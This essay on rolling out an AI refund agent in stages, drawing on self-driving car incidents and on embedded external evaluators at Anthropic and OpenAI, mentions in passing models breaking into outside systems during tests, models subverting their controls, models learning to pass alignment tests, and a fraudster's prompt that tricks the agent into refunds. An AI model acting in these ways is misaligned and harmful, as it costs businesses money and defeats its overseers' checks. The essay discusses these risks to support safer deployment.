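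Testers can find rare failures faster by creating more of the situations that can cause them. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes simulated traffic in which dangerous situations happen more often than on real roads, with a statistical correction for the difference. Suppose 2 percent of refund requests involve several orders. Testers create 500 of them, and the agent makes a serious error in 20, or 4 percent. At that rate, these errors would occur in 0.08 percent of all requests (2 percent × 4 percent), which is four fifths of the shop's limit. The shop would have to wait for about 25,000 real requests to see 500 of this kind.

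The shop still has to test simple requests. Liu and colleagues cite a finding that over 90 percent of automated vehicles' crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behavior beforehand.

### Widen one thing at a time

In August 2023 California let Cruise expand into new streets, new hours and a larger fleet at once. If an agent's results get worse after several changes like that, it is hard to tell which one was responsible. Each stage after approval in the shop's plan therefore changes only one of the share of requests, the size of the refunds and the amount of checking.

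Nubank widened its agent's permissions in a similar way. The first version could only search a knowledge base and transfer customers to an employee. Later versions could look up deliveries and, eventually, order a replacement card. *CAGE-1* (2026), a framework for evaluating business agents, sets out five levels, from an agent confined to a sandbox to one that carries out approved workflows alone. It advises most companies to start with agents that can only find information or prepare actions for a person to approve. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) adds that an agent should move up based on its demonstrated reliability. A manager can use the count of 3,000 cases to check that reliability.

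Each new kind of task needs its own count. At 50 percent of requests, the agent would receive 50 refunds a day between $50 and $200, so reaching 3,000 would take 60 days. Reaching 3,000 of the largest refunds would take 600 days, so an employee should keep approving those, which takes less than an hour a day.

An agent's tasks can also vary more than roads do. A shop's customer may write about a gift card, a customs form or a dead relative's account. The shop can give the agent a list of cases it accepts, similar to an operational design domain, and have it hand off everything else.

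However, handovers can make the record look better than it is. Gupta and colleagues note that a company can raise its agent's satisfaction score by sending difficult cases or frustrated customers straight to employees. If the shop's agent hands over the harder half of its requests, 3,000 clean cases show only how it handles the easier half. The share of handovers has to appear beside the error rate.

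### Cap the losses from attacks and shared faults

A fraudster who finds a sentence that gets the agent to issue a refund can use it 200 times and post it on a forum, and then the next 3,000 cases will look nothing like the previous 3,000. The sentence will probably work on every copy of the agent, because they all run the same model.

Testers should attack the agent at every stage, but passing these tests shows only that it resisted the attacks they thought of. The payment system should therefore enforce limits the agent can't override, such as one refund per order and a daily total. If the agent normally pays out $2,000 a day in the early stages, a $3,000 cap allows for busy days while limiting the loss if something goes wrong. The cap has to rise as the agent takes on more requests, so someone should approve each increase.

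*The Integrator Advantage* lists autonomous payment among the uses of agents to avoid. That is good advice for large payments. For small refunds with a cap, a shop can calculate in advance the most it could lose in a day and decide whether the savings justify the risk.

### Rehearse the worst day

San Francisco's blackout showed that a queue for human help can work on ordinary days but fail in an emergency. Suppose the shop's agent has been given all the small requests, 1,000 a day, and normally passes 50 of them to an employee who can deal with 96. If the courier's tracking system goes down, the agent can't confirm any returns and passes on all 1,000, which would take more than ten employees. In a pilot with 10 percent of requests, the agent would pass on only 100 during the same outage, and one employee could handle almost all of them. The shop can find the problem during the pilot by adding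 900 simulated requests to the queue.

Another drill should interrupt the payment system after it pays but before it sends a confirmation. An agent that gets no answer may try again and pay twice. Gupta and colleagues recommend building tools so that repeating a request has no further effect. For refunds, the payment system would recognise the repeated request number and not pay again.

The drill should also show how the agent stops. One Cruise car blocked a fire engine by stopping, and another dragged a woman as it pulled over. An agent that stops halfway through a refund might leave an order marked as refunded with no money sent. The agent should finish the step or undo it, then tell the customer that an employee will reply.

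### Check the fix, and every new model

Waymo said its school bus fix was in place, but its cars kept passing stopped school buses. An agent's developers can check a fix more easily, because they can replay thousands of recorded requests overnight. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety methods, recommends first replaying known failures and near misses. Developers should also test the fix on new requests, since they may have written it around those known cases. If the fault appeared in 1 of every 500 requests, they should look for 1,500 new requests in a row without it. If the fix had done nothing, the chance of such a run would be only about 5 percent.

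Gupta and colleagues argue that changing one step of an agent's instructions does not require retesting all of them, which saves time when tests are slow. But Waymo's school bus fault came from this kind of partial change. Since the shop's agent pays out money and the whole replay can be repeated cheaply, the shop should repeat it even when only one step changes.

Nubank runs its full set of tests before it changes the underlying model. When it moved from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, GPT-5 answered customers without first looking up their data, because nobody had explicitly told it to. Adding one instruction fixed this, and GPT-5 then did better on most tests.

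Models can change within weeks, so the shop may never reach 3,000 requests on one version. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes freezing the agent during a live trial and treating any changed version as a new candidate. Shadow operation makes this practical. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), which uses robots as its case study, runs the old and new versions side by side on the same live inputs and measures how far they diverge. If the shop's two versions agree on 2,950 of 3,000 requests, employees can start by reviewing the other 50. The new version still needs a live trial, but the shop can concentrate on the kinds of request on which the two versions differed.

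### Give someone the power to stop

According to anonymous sources, Cruise's chief executive wanted rapid growth and dismissed a proposal to run fewer cars. *Evidence-Governed Adoption* calls for an explicit stop condition and "an explicit authority to stop" before a live trial begins. In the shop, the head of fraud prevention could have that authority, as long as that person's bonus doesn't depend on the rollout. The stop conditions might be a second serious error before case 4,750, any leak of customer data, or a day on which payments reach the cap.

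A team can stop a rollout without switching the agent off. *Governed Capability Evolution* distinguishes removing a version at once, returning it to shadow operation, and restricting it to lower-risk settings. The shop could cut the refund limit to $20 while it investigates.

Developers can usually restore an agent's old version much faster than a company can retrieve a stranded car, but they can't recall an email, a leaked address or money that a fraudster has withdrawn. *Evidence-Governed Adoption* suggests shadow operation or human approval instead of a live trial for agents that change records or trigger other processes. Another option for small refunds is to hold each payment for 24 hours. Most customers won't mind the delay, and the shop loses no money on a mistake it discovers that day.

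### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Outsiders such as a payment company or consumer regulator can check the shop's work without seeing the software if the shop gives them the number of cases, handovers, corrections and serious errors for each version, along with the share of planted errors that reviewers caught.

AI developers have more to keep secret, for commercial and security reasons. Outside groups have tested early versions of OpenAI's models before release since GPT-4. But Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a nearly finished model come too late, because some of the worst failures may happen while the company is training the model or using it internally, and much depends on the company's own procedures. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to do embedded evaluations itself,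 but Anthropic's models did break into outside systems during the company's own tests.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding and its own. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that METR's team of six got company equipment and workspace. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto METR's conclusions.

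METR soon disputed one of Anthropic's own gates. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could publish that judgment, but not most of the reasons for its wider conclusions. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement, but they still can't check the evidence themselves.

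OpenAI announced four assessors the following month in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their terms are narrower:

- Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert the controls on them. It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.
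- METR is to examine misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to review the company's alignment tests, and takes no payment. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

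OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce writes that its own access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to more people and that it expected to deepen its relationships with them.

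Access to employees matters because they may know things the official record leaves out, as Cruise's staff did after the dragging. Under Apollo's terms, an assessor who heard about such an event from an employee would have to find independent evidence or ask the company to confirm it. Apollo can at least disclose a refusal, and a regulator would know from that alone where to look.

Transluce can take disputes over access and redactions to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive its unredacted report. If the findings call for a pause, the committee and the company will have to act on them. The shop's plan is stronger on this point because it specifies a person and a number of errors in advance.

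According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded assessment has no standards yet for what assessors should see or how they should report, and nobody has settled how to fund the assessors. Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years building capacity for this work.

More access won't by itself provide a gate for the most serious risks. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. It is also hard to tell whether training has just taught models to do well on alignment tests. An auditor can count wrong refunds, but people haven't yet agreed on what to count for loss of control or how many clean cases would be enough.
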